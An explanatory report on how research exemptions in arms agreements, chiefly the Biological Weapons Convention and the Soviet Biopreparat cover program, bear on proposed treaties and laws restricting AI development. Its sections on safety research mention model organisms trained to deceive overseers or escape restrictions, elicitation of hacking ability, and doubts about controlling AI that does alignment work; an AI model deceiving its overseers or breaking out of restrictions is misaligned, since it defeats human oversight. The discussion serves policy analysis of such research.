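# Research exemptions in AI agreements and their use as cover for prohibited development

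## What a research exemption is and why treaties have them

A research exemption is a clause in an agreement that permits otherwise forbidden work for a stated purpose, such as protection or safety. Governments still need defenses against a banned weapon because some states may stay outside the agreement and others may cheat. The people who develop those defenses have to handle the weapon or its ingredients. A vaccine developer needs the germ, and an engineer building a detector needs samples to test it on. But the same staff, rooms and materials could also be used to prepare an attack, and a government that intends to break the ban can claim that its weapons work is defensive. This report uses "cover" to mean the use of permitted work to hide, excuse or supply prohibited work.

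An agreement to restrict the development of AI would have the same problem. It would forbid some kinds of training or research (prohibited development) and would probably allow some safety research (work to make AI systems less dangerous). Published proposals differ on how much they would allow. Some safety research involves making AI systems misbehave on purpose or finding out the worst they can do. No such agreement has a record to examine, so most of the evidence has to come from older treaties. The most informative case is the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) of 1972, which the Soviet Union violated on a large scale, partly through a nominally civilian organization called Biopreparat.

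### Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention

The BWC took effect in March 1975. Its central promise is in Article I, which the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) reproduces in *Biological Weapons Convention*. Each party undertakes "never in any circumstances" to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or keep the items listed in two paragraphs. Paragraph 1 covers germs and toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification for prophylactic ...". Paragraph 2 covers weapons, equipment and means of delivery designed to use such agents for hostile purposes or in armed conflict. By UNODA's count, 189 states have accepted these terms.

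The exemption in paragraph 1 is part of the definition of what the treaty bans, not a later exception to the ban. Whether a flask of anthrax is forbidden depends on the strain, the amount and the reason for having it. The international lawyer Bakhtiyar Tuzmukhamedov (2021), in the *Introductory Note* to the convention on the UN's legal website, describes this as a "type/quantity/purpose" criterion. This has a large advantage over a list of banned germs because it does not go out of date. The arms control scholar Jozef Goldblat (1997), in *The Biological Weapons Convention*, judged the wording broad enough to cover agents that genetic engineers might create.

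The price is that an inspector could not settle the matter by looking in the flask. Nor do the parties have numbers to go by. As Goldblat points out, they have never agreed how much of an agent a vaccine program or a detector program needs, and they have no duty to declare what they hold or what they do with it. (The later treaty on chemical weapons does set quantity limits.)

Paragraph 2 has no exception for protection. The biologist and arms control campaigner Barbara Hatch Rosenberg (2003), in *Defending Against Biodefence*, treats this as deliberate and important. She reasons that most devices for spreading germs in war have no peaceful use, while germs themselves have many, so the strict limit belongs on the devices. Even so, the words "designed" and "hostile" make the ban depend partly on purpose. When Switzerland ratified, it reserved the right to decide for itself which items counted.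 The United States objected and offered its own reading, that an item is forbidden if its design shows it could have only a hostile use, or if its makers intended it to be capable of that use. Goldblat doubted that many items would meet either condition.

The word "research" does not appear in Article I, although it was in the first draft. According to Milton Leitenberg's *The Question of Offensive/Defensive Distinctions in Biological Weapons Related Research*, the British draft of July 1969 would have obliged states not to "conduct, assist or permit research aimed at production" of the banned agents and weapons. An earlier British working paper went further and would have given civil health authorities access to any research that might arouse suspicion, and opened the work to international investigation. The American and Soviet diplomats who wrote the final text left research out. Goldblat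 suggests one reason was that research on agents for civilian ends is hard to tell from military research, whether defensive or offensive. That may well be right, but leaving research out only moved the difficulty to the border between research, which the treaty does not restrict, and development, which it does. Leitenberg notes that diplomats have never agreed where that border lies.

### What the exception was for

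According to the United Nations' *Report of the Conference of the Committee on Disarmament* (1971), the Dutch and Italian delegations suggested the word "protective". The United States and the Soviet Union then stated that it "in no sense provided a basis for circumventing the convention" and only made clear that states could keep developing devices and methods to protect people against biological agents.

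Goldblat uses the negotiating record to interpret the listed purposes. "Prophylactic" covers medical diagnosis, treatment and immunization. "Protective" covers masks and clothing, air and water filters, detectors and alarms, and decontamination equipment. A state may not keep a stock of germs to deter an enemy or to retaliate, even though both could be called protection. "Other peaceful purposes" remained vague, and Goldblat could only assume that it includes scientific experiments.

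The United States, one of the two main drafters, had already adopted a wider view of what defense requires. When President Nixon gave up biological weapons in November 1969, the National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969) limited American programs to research and development for defensive purposes such as immunization. But this did "not preclude research into those offensive aspects" of biological agents that the government needed to understand to know what defenses to build. Even a purely defensive program "would require some offensive R&D", according to the staff study behind the decision, which Leitenberg quotes.

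This argument is hard to dismiss. An engineer cannot choose a filter without some idea of the particles an attacker would spray. But the memorandum sets no limit on the word "necessary", and in practice the people who run a defensive program are the first to decide how much knowledge of attack they need. Leitenberg asks what evidence American officials would use to call another country's program offensive if they consider it permissible to build a single munition and test it for defensive purposes. Would it be a test, and if so, how large? Would it be production, and of how much? He reports that nobody has answered these questions.

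### Why the convention has no inspectors

A purpose-based exemption seems to require someone to check purposes, but the BWC has no one to do this. The British government, which had proposed the treaty, explained why in Parliament. In a written answer in Hansard's *Geneva Disarmament Committee Draft Treaty* (1969), the minister George Thomson said that inspection of biological sites would have to be so intrusive that many states would refuse it, and that it would still not guarantee against secret production. Another minister, Fred Mulley, had said that July that no inspection in advance could guarantee that illicit manufacture was not taking place (Hansard, 1969).

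Nuclear treaties of the same period did have a body to check compliance. Tuzmukhamedov notes that the Non-Proliferation Treaty relied on the International Atomic Energy Agency. The difference is partly because inspectors can keep accounts of uranium and plutonium, whereas a technician can grow a large batch of bacteria from a vial, use or destroy the batch, and still have the vial to grow more from. Goldblat considers such accounting impracticable for biological agents.

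He also gives a strategic reason. Biological weapons seemed unpredictable and of limited use in combat, so the negotiators thought that a cheat would gain little and that the others could do without verification. Armies had used chemical weapons and might use them again, so the negotiators put off that ban until they could agree on intrusive checks. This part of the reasoning would apply poorly to AI, because a state or company that secretly trained a forbidden system might gain a great deal.

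The British argument about guarantees was also weaker than it sounds, because an inspection that catches some violators, or makes violation slower and more expensive, has value even if it cannot prove innocence. When the UN General Assembly endorsed the text by 110 votes to none, France abstained, partly because it found the international controls inadequate, according to the U.S. Department of State's narrative of the convention.

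The parties must consult one another and may complain to the Security Council. Any of the five permanent members can veto action there, and Goldblat records that the negotiators turned down a proposal for the five to waive the veto on investigations. In 1986 the parties added confidence-building measures, in which states report their activities to one another without formal verification. Talks on a binding protocol with on-site checks broke down in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft.

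A new working group has been negotiating since the 2022 review conference. According to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026), in late August 2026 the group had five working days of negotiation left, all in December. The verification text under discussion deals with what later talks about verification might cover.

### The AI work that an exemption would have to cover

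Four activities come up again and again in arguments about what an AI agreement should permit.

Red-teaming means attacking a system, with permission, to find its weaknesses. A company might pay someone to try to trick its customer service chatbot into revealing another customer's address. If the attempt works, the company can fix the weakness before a thief finds it.

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something harmful. Testers might set up a practice computer network with no real data on it, tell the model to break in, and record how far it gets. The developer can use the result to decide whether to release the model, and with what safeguards.

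Such a test is misleading if the model performs below its ability. Elicitation is the prompting, tools or further training that testers use to bring out the most a model can do. Suppose the model fails to break into the practice network when asked once, but succeeds after the testers give it hacking software, let it try a hundred times, and train it on worked examples of similar problems. The second result is the one that matters for safety, because a determined criminal would do the same.

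In AI, a model organism is a model that researchers have deliberately given a bad trait to study that trait. The term comes from biology, where researchers study disease in mice or fruit flies. AI researchers might train a small model to give sensible health advice while subtly steering people towards one brand of painkiller, then ask colleagues who have not been told about the bias to find it. If the colleagues fail, their detection methods need improving.

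Some of these activities conflict with a ban more than others. Red-teaming a chatbot that is already on sale would conflict with few agreements. Elicitation is more of a problem, because the tools and training that raise a model's test score may also make it more useful outside the test. That brings it close to capabilities research, work that makes AI systems more able or cheaper to build, whatever the motive. Researchers who make a model organism deliberately produce the kind of fault people fear, much as a vaccine laboratory keeps the live germ.

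The comparison with biology is limited, though, because a vaccine laboratory needs the pathogen, while much AI safety research uses small models that an agreement aimed at the largest training runs would not restrict. The exemption matters most for research that needs the strongest models or whose results would help someone build them.

### Four problems that call for different remedies

People who worry about research exemptions tend to have one of four situations in mind, and they often misunderstand each other because they don't say which. An outsider may find the situations hard to tell apart. Leitenberg concluded in 1970 that one could perhaps separate offensive from defensive research. But he admits that the method is circular, because the verdict on any one project depended largely on what one already knew or suspected about the national program around it.

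The Soviet Union told the other parties that it possessed no prohibited agents or weapons. Goldblat records that this was untrue and that the Russian authorities admitted a breach in 1992. A sharper definition of "protective" would not have helped, because the government was lying about the facts. To detect deliberate concealment, the other parties need means such as intelligence, people willing to talk, and a right to visit undeclared sites.

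A program can drift from defense to offense without anyone deciding to break the treaty. Staff go from studying a threat to copying it, and each project looks like a small extension of the last. Rosenberg sees this drift in the United States. In 1989 the Department of Defense said its biological defense program developed no weapons, "even defensive ones". In September 2001 the *New York Times* revealed three secret projects at defense and intelligence agencies. One team had built a plant from off-the-shelf parts to make harmless stand-ins for anthrax. Another planned to engineer a vaccine-resistant strain of anthrax. The Central Intelligence Agency had built and tested a small bomb based on a Soviet design.

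The agency's lawyers held that the bomb was legal, and officials added that it had no fuse and so was not a working weapon. Rosenberg replies that paragraph 2 has no exception for defense, and she reports that the most senior American officials did not know about most of the secret projects. She was campaigning for stricter monitoring, and a reader who accepts the lawyers' view will consider the projects lawful defensive work. Either way, insiders were judging the limits of their own program in secret. The remedy for drift is to have someone outside the program review each project before work begins. Searching for hidden sites would do little, since the staff may believe they have nothing to hide.

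Honest research can also strengthen the capability a treaty forbids. Leitenberg's example is the mousepox study, in which Australian scientists who wanted a virus to make mice infertile produced one that killed even vaccinated mice. Nobody questioned their motives, and the project would have passed both a purpose test and an inspection. An AI laboratory could likewise aid a weapons program by publishing an elicitation method that works as well for that program as for a safety test. Controlling who may see, copy or build on the results helps in such cases.

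The BWC also fails innocent states that are wrongly accused. Goldblat observes that no impartial international body can clear a state under suspicion, and that others can make careless charges "with impunity". In May 2002 the American official John Bolton declared that Cuba had "at least a limited offensive biological warfare research and development effort". Leitenberg reports that Bolton offered no evidence. Fidel Castro answered that the doors of Cuba's institutions were open, but no international organization sent a team. A private group from Washington toured nine sites that October, on the understanding that this was not an inspection. It saw only five of the eleven relevant institutes that Cuba had listed in its reports to the other treaty parties. Two years later Bolton conceded that the intelligence was "problematic" but still called Cuba a threat. The charge is unproven, and Cuba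 had no accepted way to disprove it. An accused laboratory needs a procedure that can clear it, with investigators whom both sides trust.

These remedies can conflict. A laboratory that opens its records to dispel suspicion may reveal a dangerous method to everyone who reads them, but keeping the method secret will make suspicious outsiders think it has something to hide.

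## How AI proposals treat safety research

Governments have not agreed on any treaty that stops the development of powerful AI. There are only a handful of drafts, some legislation and a few company promises, and they treat safety research very differently. Under one draft, American and Chinese officials could approve or refuse each large project. Other proposals would reserve the riskiest work for a single international laboratory. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, has promised a waiting period that does not appear to cover safety research.

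### Training limits and carve-outs in the Scher draft

The most detailed proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They want a halt that could last for decades. They use "artificial superintelligence" to mean an AI so far beyond people in ability that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity.

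Scher and colleagues measure training in FLOP, or floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps a computer performs. Article IV of their draft agreement bans any training run above 10^24 FLOP (a one followed by 24 zeros). DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about four times that. A lower limit of 10^23 FLOP applies to further training of models that existed before the agreement. As of mid-2025, 50 to 100 models were already above the main limit, and anyone could download many of them. Scher and colleagues reason that governments cannot stop people from using these models but can stop large modifications to them.

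Training runs above 10^22 FLOP need approval. Nobody has to report smaller runs or ask permission for them, so a team could build a small model organism. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week and 10^24 in about two years.

Above that level, the developer must hand over all the training code and data and may use only techniques on an approved list. This could obstruct honest safety work. For example, if researchers invented a training method that makes models less deceptive, they could try it only on small models until the agreement's technical body added it to the list.

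Article IV(4) is the draft's closest equivalent to a research exemption. The technical body may authorize carve-outs for "activities such as safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology" and other activities that its director considers safe. A carve-out can allow a supervised run above 10^24, which is otherwise banned, or make approval the default for a run between 10^22 and 10^24.

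The clause requires "other activities" to be safe, which is different from serving safety. A large model organism trained to deceive its overseers serves safety, but a director might well refuse to call it safe. The listed examples also leave out alignment research, the work of making AI systems pursue what people intend. The clause mentions runs above the 10^24 limit, but not runs above the 10^23 limit on further training. A team would hit that lower limit if it did large-scale elicitation on an existing model or turned it into a model organism. The general wording probably covers such a project, but a negotiator who cared about safety research would want this stated explicitly.

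### Who decides, and what happens without permission

Under Article II, the parties must assume that AI development beyond the limits is aimed at creating superintelligence, unless the technical body has authorized it. Under the Biological Weapons Convention, by contrast, a state can hold anthrax and argue that its purpose is protective. A laboratory caught by inspectors with an unapproved run of 10^25 FLOP would gain little by calling it a safety experiment. For runs of that size, the presumption avoids the circular reasoning that Leitenberg found in judgments about biological research, but it does so by moving the argument about purpose to the laboratory's application for permission.

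An Executive Council with two initial members, the United States and China, has the final say. It appoints the technical body's director for a four-year term and can recall them. Either member can veto any decision of the technical body, including a carve-out. For runs above 10^22, an American and a Chinese inspector at the site must also approve in writing. If a French institute wanted to train a large model for an alignment experiment, the United States or China could stop it for reasons unrelated to safety. Scher and colleagues defend the arrangement as realistic because no agreement would work without both countries.

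### Restricted research

Limits on training would not stay effective for long if training kept getting more efficient. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that better algorithms cut the operations needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that once took 10^24 FLOP would take only 10^22 after a little over four years, and nobody would have to report it. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, improved efficiency by a factor of about seven on its own.

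Article VIII therefore also restricts some research. It covers research on methods for training general-purpose AI that would "significantly" raise capabilities or "dramatically" cut the computing required, on training methods that work outside monitored sites, and on better AI chips. A Research Controls division classifies this research as controlled or prohibited. Governments monitor controlled research and let the division review it. Nobody may conduct, fund, teach or publish prohibited research.

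Article VIII contains no criteria for sorting research, so much depends on the division's judgment. Each party has a representative in the division, and researchers can ask it for a ruling. In an emergency, the technical body's director can move the boundary immediately, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it.

Article VIII leaves research on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, unrestricted, but it does not mention safety research. Whether safety research is allowed would therefore depend on what it produces, whatever the motive. An interpretability team, which studies what happens inside a model, might notice that most of the training data contributes nothing, and so find a way to train at a tenth of the cost. The team would then have done restricted research by accident. For such cases, Scher and colleagues propose in Article IX that each country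 set up a secure channel for reporting and containing accidental discoveries.

Elicitation could count as either permitted or prohibited research. Article II's definition of frontier training methods includes further training but excludes techniques such as prompting, which do not change the model itself. In their commentary on Article VIII, which is broader than the clause, Scher and colleagues write that the ban would also need to cover better algorithms for running a finished model. Testers use such algorithms to raise a model's score.

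*Article VIII*, another version of the clause on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is stricter. It restricts any improvement to frontier methods that raises capabilities or efficiency, even slightly, and all research into kinds of AI other than machine learning. Much alignment work could fall under that wording, because a model that follows instructions more reliably is often more useful too.

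### International laboratories and audits

Some proposals exempt an institution instead of a purpose. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) describe several in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, their review of proposals from 2023 onwards. Tolga Bilge would allow only a Joint AI Safety Laboratory to develop models above 10^23 FLOP, and would forbid everyone, including the laboratory, to exceed 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. The laboratory would also work on alignment. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil would give a Multinational AGI Consortium a similar monopoly above 10^24 FLOP.

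An inspector could apply such a rule without judging anyone's motives, because it depends only on who is running the training. But the laboratory would still be building models too dangerous for anyone else to build, and its staff could take what they learned home to national programs.

Scholefield and colleagues propose a Conditional AI Safety Treaty that would require audits of developers above a threshold of compute, the processing work that AI chips do. Auditors would examine the developers' models, information security and management. An international network of government AI safety institutes could pause development if it judged the risk unacceptable. The developer's purpose has no obvious part in either the compute threshold for audits or the judgment of risk.

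Their review also shows how difficult the auditors' job would be under this plan. Researchers do not yet know how to make evaluations that are valid, reliable and comprehensive, and rewording a prompt can change a system's score considerably. The UK's AI safety institute has said that evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. If a treaty makes permission depend on audits, people will have to keep improving those audits, and they will need capable models to practice on. This is a reason to allow some exemption even in a treaty whose restrictions apply regardless of purpose.

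### Existing law and a bill in Congress

Article 2 of the European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, exempts systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. The EU can exempt research because the Act mainly covers products that companies sell or put to use. An agreement meant to stop anyone from building a dangerous model could not copy this exemption, because most of the building takes place in research laboratories.

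In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reported that the bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the most advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison. Cappelletti described the bill as unlikely to pass Congress.

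Bernie Sanders' proposed ban would reach well beyond superintelligence. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that displays even one of six "precursor" traits. These include the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research and the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. Reason objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has these traits.

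The same wording would also ban models that safety researchers need. An evaluator who obtained a copy of a commercial model to measure how well it hacks would possess a banned system, unless another provision allowed it. So would a team that trained a model organism to break out of its restrictions. Good intentions might not protect these researchers much, since the criminal penalties apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones.

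*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's one-page summary of their bill, lists no exemption for research. This is weak evidence that the bill has none, because a one-page summary has little room for exceptions. Sanders and Casar want the new agency to monitor frontier systems for dangerous capabilities and supervise the removal of those capabilities. Both tasks require dangerous capability evaluations, so somebody would need the right to run them, if only inside the government.

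Their definition of superintelligence creates another difficulty for testers because it includes systems that "can easily be modified" to match human performance across a broad range of tasks. Testers use elicitation partly to find out how easily someone could modify a model, so a successful experiment could show that a model everyone thought was legal had always been banned.

### Waiting periods

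Scher and colleagues focused on training because, in August 2025, they did not think running existing models could do much to help create superintelligence. That assumption now looks wrong. As Reason recounts, the nonprofit evaluator METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development. An agreement written now would have to govern how people use new models as well as how they train them.

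Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in September for slower growth in capabilities so that "risk prevention has time to keep up" (Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*). *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei (2026)) still rejects a general pause but outlines legislation that would include a speed limit. This would be a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days during which a significantly more capable new model "cannot be used to enhance the capabilities of future frontier AI models" (quoted by the forecaster Eli Lifland; Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*).

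Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström 2026) quotes the company's commitment not to apply the new model during that time to "research aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models". That wording restricts only capabilities research. Staff could use the model for safety research from the first day, so what a leading company may do with its best model would already depend on whether the work is labelled "safety".

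There are good reasons to let safety work go ahead. Developers have to test a new model before they can trust it, and the model may be their best tool for finding faults in other systems. But the promise's phrase "aimed at" makes the researchers' motive decisive, while "used to enhance", the wording for legislation, is closer to a test of effects. Suppose a safety team spends the first week using the new model to build an automatic grader that catches dishonest answers, and the company later uses the grader to train the next model, which turns out more honest and also more able. The team kept the promise because it never aimed at capabilities, but a regulator could still object under the wording for legislation.

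Small leaks of this kind would matter because the expected delays are short. Lifland and colleagues modeled a 60 to 90 day wait that began in January 2027 and applied to every improvement. It delayed the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, compared with about two weeks for a 14-day wait. If safety work carried part of a new model's benefit into its successor during the wait, the delay would presumably be shorter. Häggström criticizes the 14-day wait as hopelessly inadequate, but a longer wait with the same wording would have the same gap.

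### Whether to exempt safety research at all

The case for exempting safety research from a halt is that researchers need to use the time the halt provides. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the restrictions once alignment researchers have a years-long record of solving the field's problems and experts agree that the methods work. If the agreement stopped alignment research, nobody could meet that condition, and governments would have to either keep the ban forever or lift it with the danger as great as before. The ban might also fail early because of a covert project or a country that never joined. The world would then depend on whatever safety knowledge it had by then.

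A skeptic can answer that most red-teaming, much interpretability work and many model-organism studies need no exemption, because they can be done with small or existing models. The projects that do need an exemption are the ones that most resemble prohibited development.

This answer is a good one for present methods. It is less convincing if the hardest alignment problems appear only in more capable systems, as Scher and colleagues expect, because research on small or old models could then miss them. But they expect this to be so dangerous because humanity might not recover from a failure at that level of capability, which is also a reason not to build such systems for study.

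Much of the disagreement is about whether AI should do the alignment research. Some companies plan to automate it, and anyone who shares their hopes will want an exemption wide enough for very capable models. Scher and colleagues call this an irresponsible gamble. They doubt that early systems could solve the problem quickly, or that people could trust or control the systems doing the work. Someone who agrees with them can accept a much narrower exemption.

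The main worry about any exemption is that a company or government that wanted to continue prohibited development would relabel it as safety research. A large model has the same abilities whether it was built for a safety experiment or for sale, and its makers can change their minds after training it. Under the Scher draft, an applicant for an exemption above the ban's threshold must reveal its code and data, and the technical body can demand copies of the model and order a pause. These rules make it hard to disguise the purpose of a large training run. They offer much less protection when the research produces an idea, because nobody can take an idea away from the people who had it.

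A blunter policy would count all AI research as capabilities research and put it under a single limit. Inspectors would count chips and FLOP without arguing about motives. Scher and colleagues favor numerical limits partly because numbers prevent disputes about the meaning of words. But under a single limit, safety teams would compete with product teams for the same allowance, and a company with rivals close behind would be tempted to give safety work too little of it. A separate safety allowance would again let companies label capabilities research as safety research, although a fixed total would at least limit the damage from false labels.

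A single limit could not replace rules about content either, because some of the yearly gain in efficiency comes from ideas that researchers can test on small models, well below any practical limit. Someone would still have to decide which findings a safety team may publish.

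## How the Soviet Union hid weapons work in Biopreparat

At the end of 1971, the Central Committee of the Soviet Communist Party approved a huge expansion of a biological weapons program that dated from 1928 (Leitenberg, 2014, *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*). The Soviet Union signed the BWC a few months later. In *Nuclear Blindness* (1999), the former British intelligence officer Christopher Davis writes that Soviet leaders thought the treaty was a "worthless piece of paper" and did not believe the United States would be foolish enough to give up its own biological weapons.

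*The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) traces the expansion mainly to two men, and nothing suggests that the wording of Article I prompted it. General Yefim Smirnov ran the existing program and had to defend it against officers who thought nuclear weapons had made it pointless. The biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov wanted Soviet biology to catch up with Western genetics. According to a possibly apocryphal story, he said that the Central Committee would never pay for ten new drugs, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support". Several former weapons scientists did tell Zilinskas and Leitenberg that Ovchinnikov had no personal interest in weapons, which would mean he was using a weapons program to get money for biology.

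### The organization

The Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, formed and funded Biopreparat in 1973 and 1974. Officially it was a civilian organization for pharmaceutical research and production. A 1974 decree also launched a biotechnology program for medicine, agriculture and industry, which made a large new network of institutes look natural. But the institutes that worked on weapons took orders from the 15th Directorate of the Ministry of Defense.

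Biopreparat's institutes specialized in different kinds of work. A presentation from the University of Maryland (2013) lists Obolensk, near Moscow, as the site for work on bacteria and Koltsovo, in Siberia, as the site for work on viruses. An institute in Leningrad worked on formulations, and one at Lyubuchany worked on immunology and vaccines.

Estimates of the program's size differ partly because people count different things. Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities in the whole weapons program, which included sites under the ministries of defense, agriculture and health. In *Dr. Christopher Davis*, an American television interview by Frontline, Davis put the civilian side alone at some 50 establishments, including equipment factories and institutes that did only legitimate work. He estimated that tens of thousands of people worked there over 25 years,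 and that the government spent about 1.5 billion rubles when it expanded the program in the early 1970s. Davis was an intelligence officer, and his figures are estimates that don't come from Soviet accounts.

Much of the production capacity was reserved for a crisis. Leitenberg reports at least seven or eight plants that together could have started making thousands of tons of agent within a year of an order. These plants could make ordinary products in peacetime, and an inspector who visited then would find no weapons.

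### Cover stories

Soviet officials called a cover story a "legend", and each secret activity had one. Biopreparat presented itself to the outside world as a drug and biotechnology organization. Local officials who became curious about one of its institutes were told that its research was secret because it was defensive, according to a Biopreparat scientist interviewed for Zilinskas (2006), in *The Anti-Plague System and the Soviet Biological Warfare Program*. Unlike the industrial story, the defensive one explained why the institute needed so much secrecy.

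Most of the staff did not know the purpose of their work either. Someone who handled a dangerous virus might believe the aim was to develop a vaccine. The scientists Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed had all attended briefings at which the KGB, the Soviet security service, told them that the United States was still developing biological weapons and that the Soviet Union had to do the same.

### The real defensive program

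The defensive story was believable because the Soviet Union did have a large defensive program, code-named Problem 5. The program to develop weapons against people was called Ferment. Much of Problem 5's work took place in the anti-plague system, a network of public health institutes and field stations that dealt with dangerous infections.

In one Problem 5 project, scientists tested antibiotics from around the world against dangerous bacteria. In another, they prepared to detect and treat Ebola and other exotic viruses that visitors might bring to the 1980 Moscow Olympics. The anti-plague system also trained mobile teams that could set up a laboratory within hours. These teams helped contain cholera outbreaks in Georgia in the 1970s.

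Weapons scientists benefited from anti-plague research. Anti-plague researchers collected germs in the field and had orders to tell Biopreparat and the Ministry of Defense about especially virulent strains. Their reports on growing and handling dangerous germs saved the weapons laboratories from repeating the studies. The researchers also trained military scientists, some of whom probably went on to weapons work.

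The clearest case is the anti-plague institute in Volgograd, which had a large collection of the bacteria that cause glanders and melioidosis, two animal diseases that people can also catch. According to Zilinskas, from 1983 to 1990 it supplied Biopreparat with organisms and efficient methods of growing them. Scientists at Lyubuchany studied the immune response, and scientists at Obolensk turned the strains into weapons and began pilot production.

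Few of the defensive scientists could have objected, because Ferment was kept secret from nearly all of them. Ferment scientists in Biopreparat did know about Problem 5, because it was their cover story. No independent body separated the two programs. The Ministry of Defense set the tasks for Problem 5 and received the final reports, and its 15th Directorate was in charge of both defense and offense.

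Zilinskas thinks the anti-plague system played a minor part in the weapons program, and much of his evidence comes from interviews with unnamed scientists. NTI's *Russia's Major Elements of the Soviet BW Program* (2011) calls the extent of Problem 5's involvement in offensive work "unclear".

### The Sverdlovsk outbreak

In 1979 an anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk, an industrial city in the Urals, killed 68 people, according to The Guardian (2001). Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, but local people had doubts. According to a Soviet press report that the CIA translated, the dead were mostly men of healthy age from one part of the city, with a closed military compound.

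The compound housed an institute whose stated purpose was research on military hygiene, but Zilinskas writes that its main job was to mass-produce germs for weapons. An accident at a production building released anthrax spores, and the wind carried them over parts of the city and six villages beyond it.

Foreign governments suspected this but could not prove it. Anthrax also occurs naturally, and had killed 3,500 farm animals in the Soviet Union as recently as 1960. In 1988 three Soviet medical officials, invited by the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, traveled to the United States to argue that the outbreak was natural. One of them, Petr Burgasov, had been a deputy head of the Soviet defensive program. Another, Vladimir Sergeyev, had received research results from Problem 5. The false explanation therefore came from people with expertise in disease control.

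*The Story of the Deadly Anthrax Outbreak*, in The National Interest, reports that Meselson later investigated in Russia with permission from President Boris Yeltsin's government and found evidence that the anthrax had leaked from a weapons facility. It also reports that people in Russia still treat the cause as an open question.

Soviet officials did not use the protective exemption to explain the deaths. They could have admitted an accident and said the laboratory was testing vaccines, which the BWC allows. But foreign governments would then have asked why a vaccine laboratory had enough spores to kill dozens of people.

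### Pasechnik and the visits of January 1991

Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of Biopreparat's institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in late October 1989. The British and American governments protested to Moscow the following spring. Leitenberg counts as many as fifteen occasions between May 1990 and July 1991 when Western leaders and officials pressed Mikhail Gorbachev and his foreign minister to close the program. Gorbachev repeatedly denied that it existed, but he agreed to let a British and American team visit four Biopreparat institutes.

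The negotiations gave the institutes time to prepare. An American member of the team told PBS that Soviet negotiators stonewalled for two weeks in London in December. When the team arrived in January, Davis found the buildings spotless and the hosts ready with long speeches.

At Obolensk, Davis entered a steel test chamber and asked for the light to be turned on. His hosts told him the bulb or the switch was broken. When a colleague handed him a flashlight, a Soviet escort grabbed it and would not let go for some minutes. The inside of the door was badly dented, and Davis thought the dents came from explosive tests, in which scientists studied how a bomb would spread germs. His hosts said workmen had hammered the door because it did not fit. They kept other parts of the site closed, citing quarantine.

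At Koltsovo, technical staff said they were researching smallpox, and senior officials then contradicted them. The team also saw chambers suitable for testing how a virus spreads through the air. In Leningrad, officials said that similar chambers were for agricultural projects and that milling machines were for grinding salt.

Davis had no doubt about what the team had seen. But the visitors could not examine documents, the two sides disagreed about taking samples, and there was little time. Much of the equipment also had possible innocent uses. The scientists at Koltsovo, for example, had a model of how airborne particles travel over towns. They said it was for tracking pollution from chimneys, and it could have been used for that too. Davis conceded that anyone can claim to study a virus out of scientific curiosity. He and his colleagues relied on the wider context, including what Pasechnik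 had already told them, to judge whether an explanation was credible.

A Soviet delegation visited four American sites that December. At Pine Bluff, Arkansas, it saw dilapidated storage bunkers and derelict lines for filling weapons. Davis thought these should have convinced anyone that the American program was over, but the Soviet side claimed the United States had merely mothballed it.

### Yeltsin's admission and the trilateral visits

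Russian President Boris Yeltsin admitted in early 1992 that the Soviet program had been offensive. According to The Spectator (1993), he confirmed this in a decree that April, and Russian diplomats later told the United Nations that the research had taken place at sites including Leningrad, Obolensk and Koltsovo. Kanatjan Alibekov, a former deputy director of Biopreparat, reached the United States in 1992 and became known as Ken Alibek. He had been on the Soviet side during the 1991 visits and confirmed that his colleagues had deceived the inspectors.

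Yeltsin promised to close the program and dismiss the officers who ran it, but Leitenberg reports they kept their jobs. After further defectors said the work was continuing, Russia, Britain and the United States issued a joint statement in September 1992. Russia agreed to visits to non-military biological sites, and later to military ones.

That November a Russian commission investigated Pasechnik's old institute. The American and British observers asked the questions while the Russian members looked on. The commission concluded that the institute was doing nothing improper at the time, but this finding did not cover the institute's earlier work.

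In 1993 and 1994, British and American teams returned to Obolensk and visited three other sites, Pokrov, Berdsk and Omutninsk. At those three they saw hardened buildings for large-scale production, chambers for testing airborne germs and space for weapon-filling lines. Russian officials said that adjoining plants were separate organizations, which the teams could see only if they gave up other sites on the agreed list. The teams found good evidence of past weapons work, which Yeltsin had already admitted, but they could not tell whether the work had stopped everywhere because the military laboratories remained closed.

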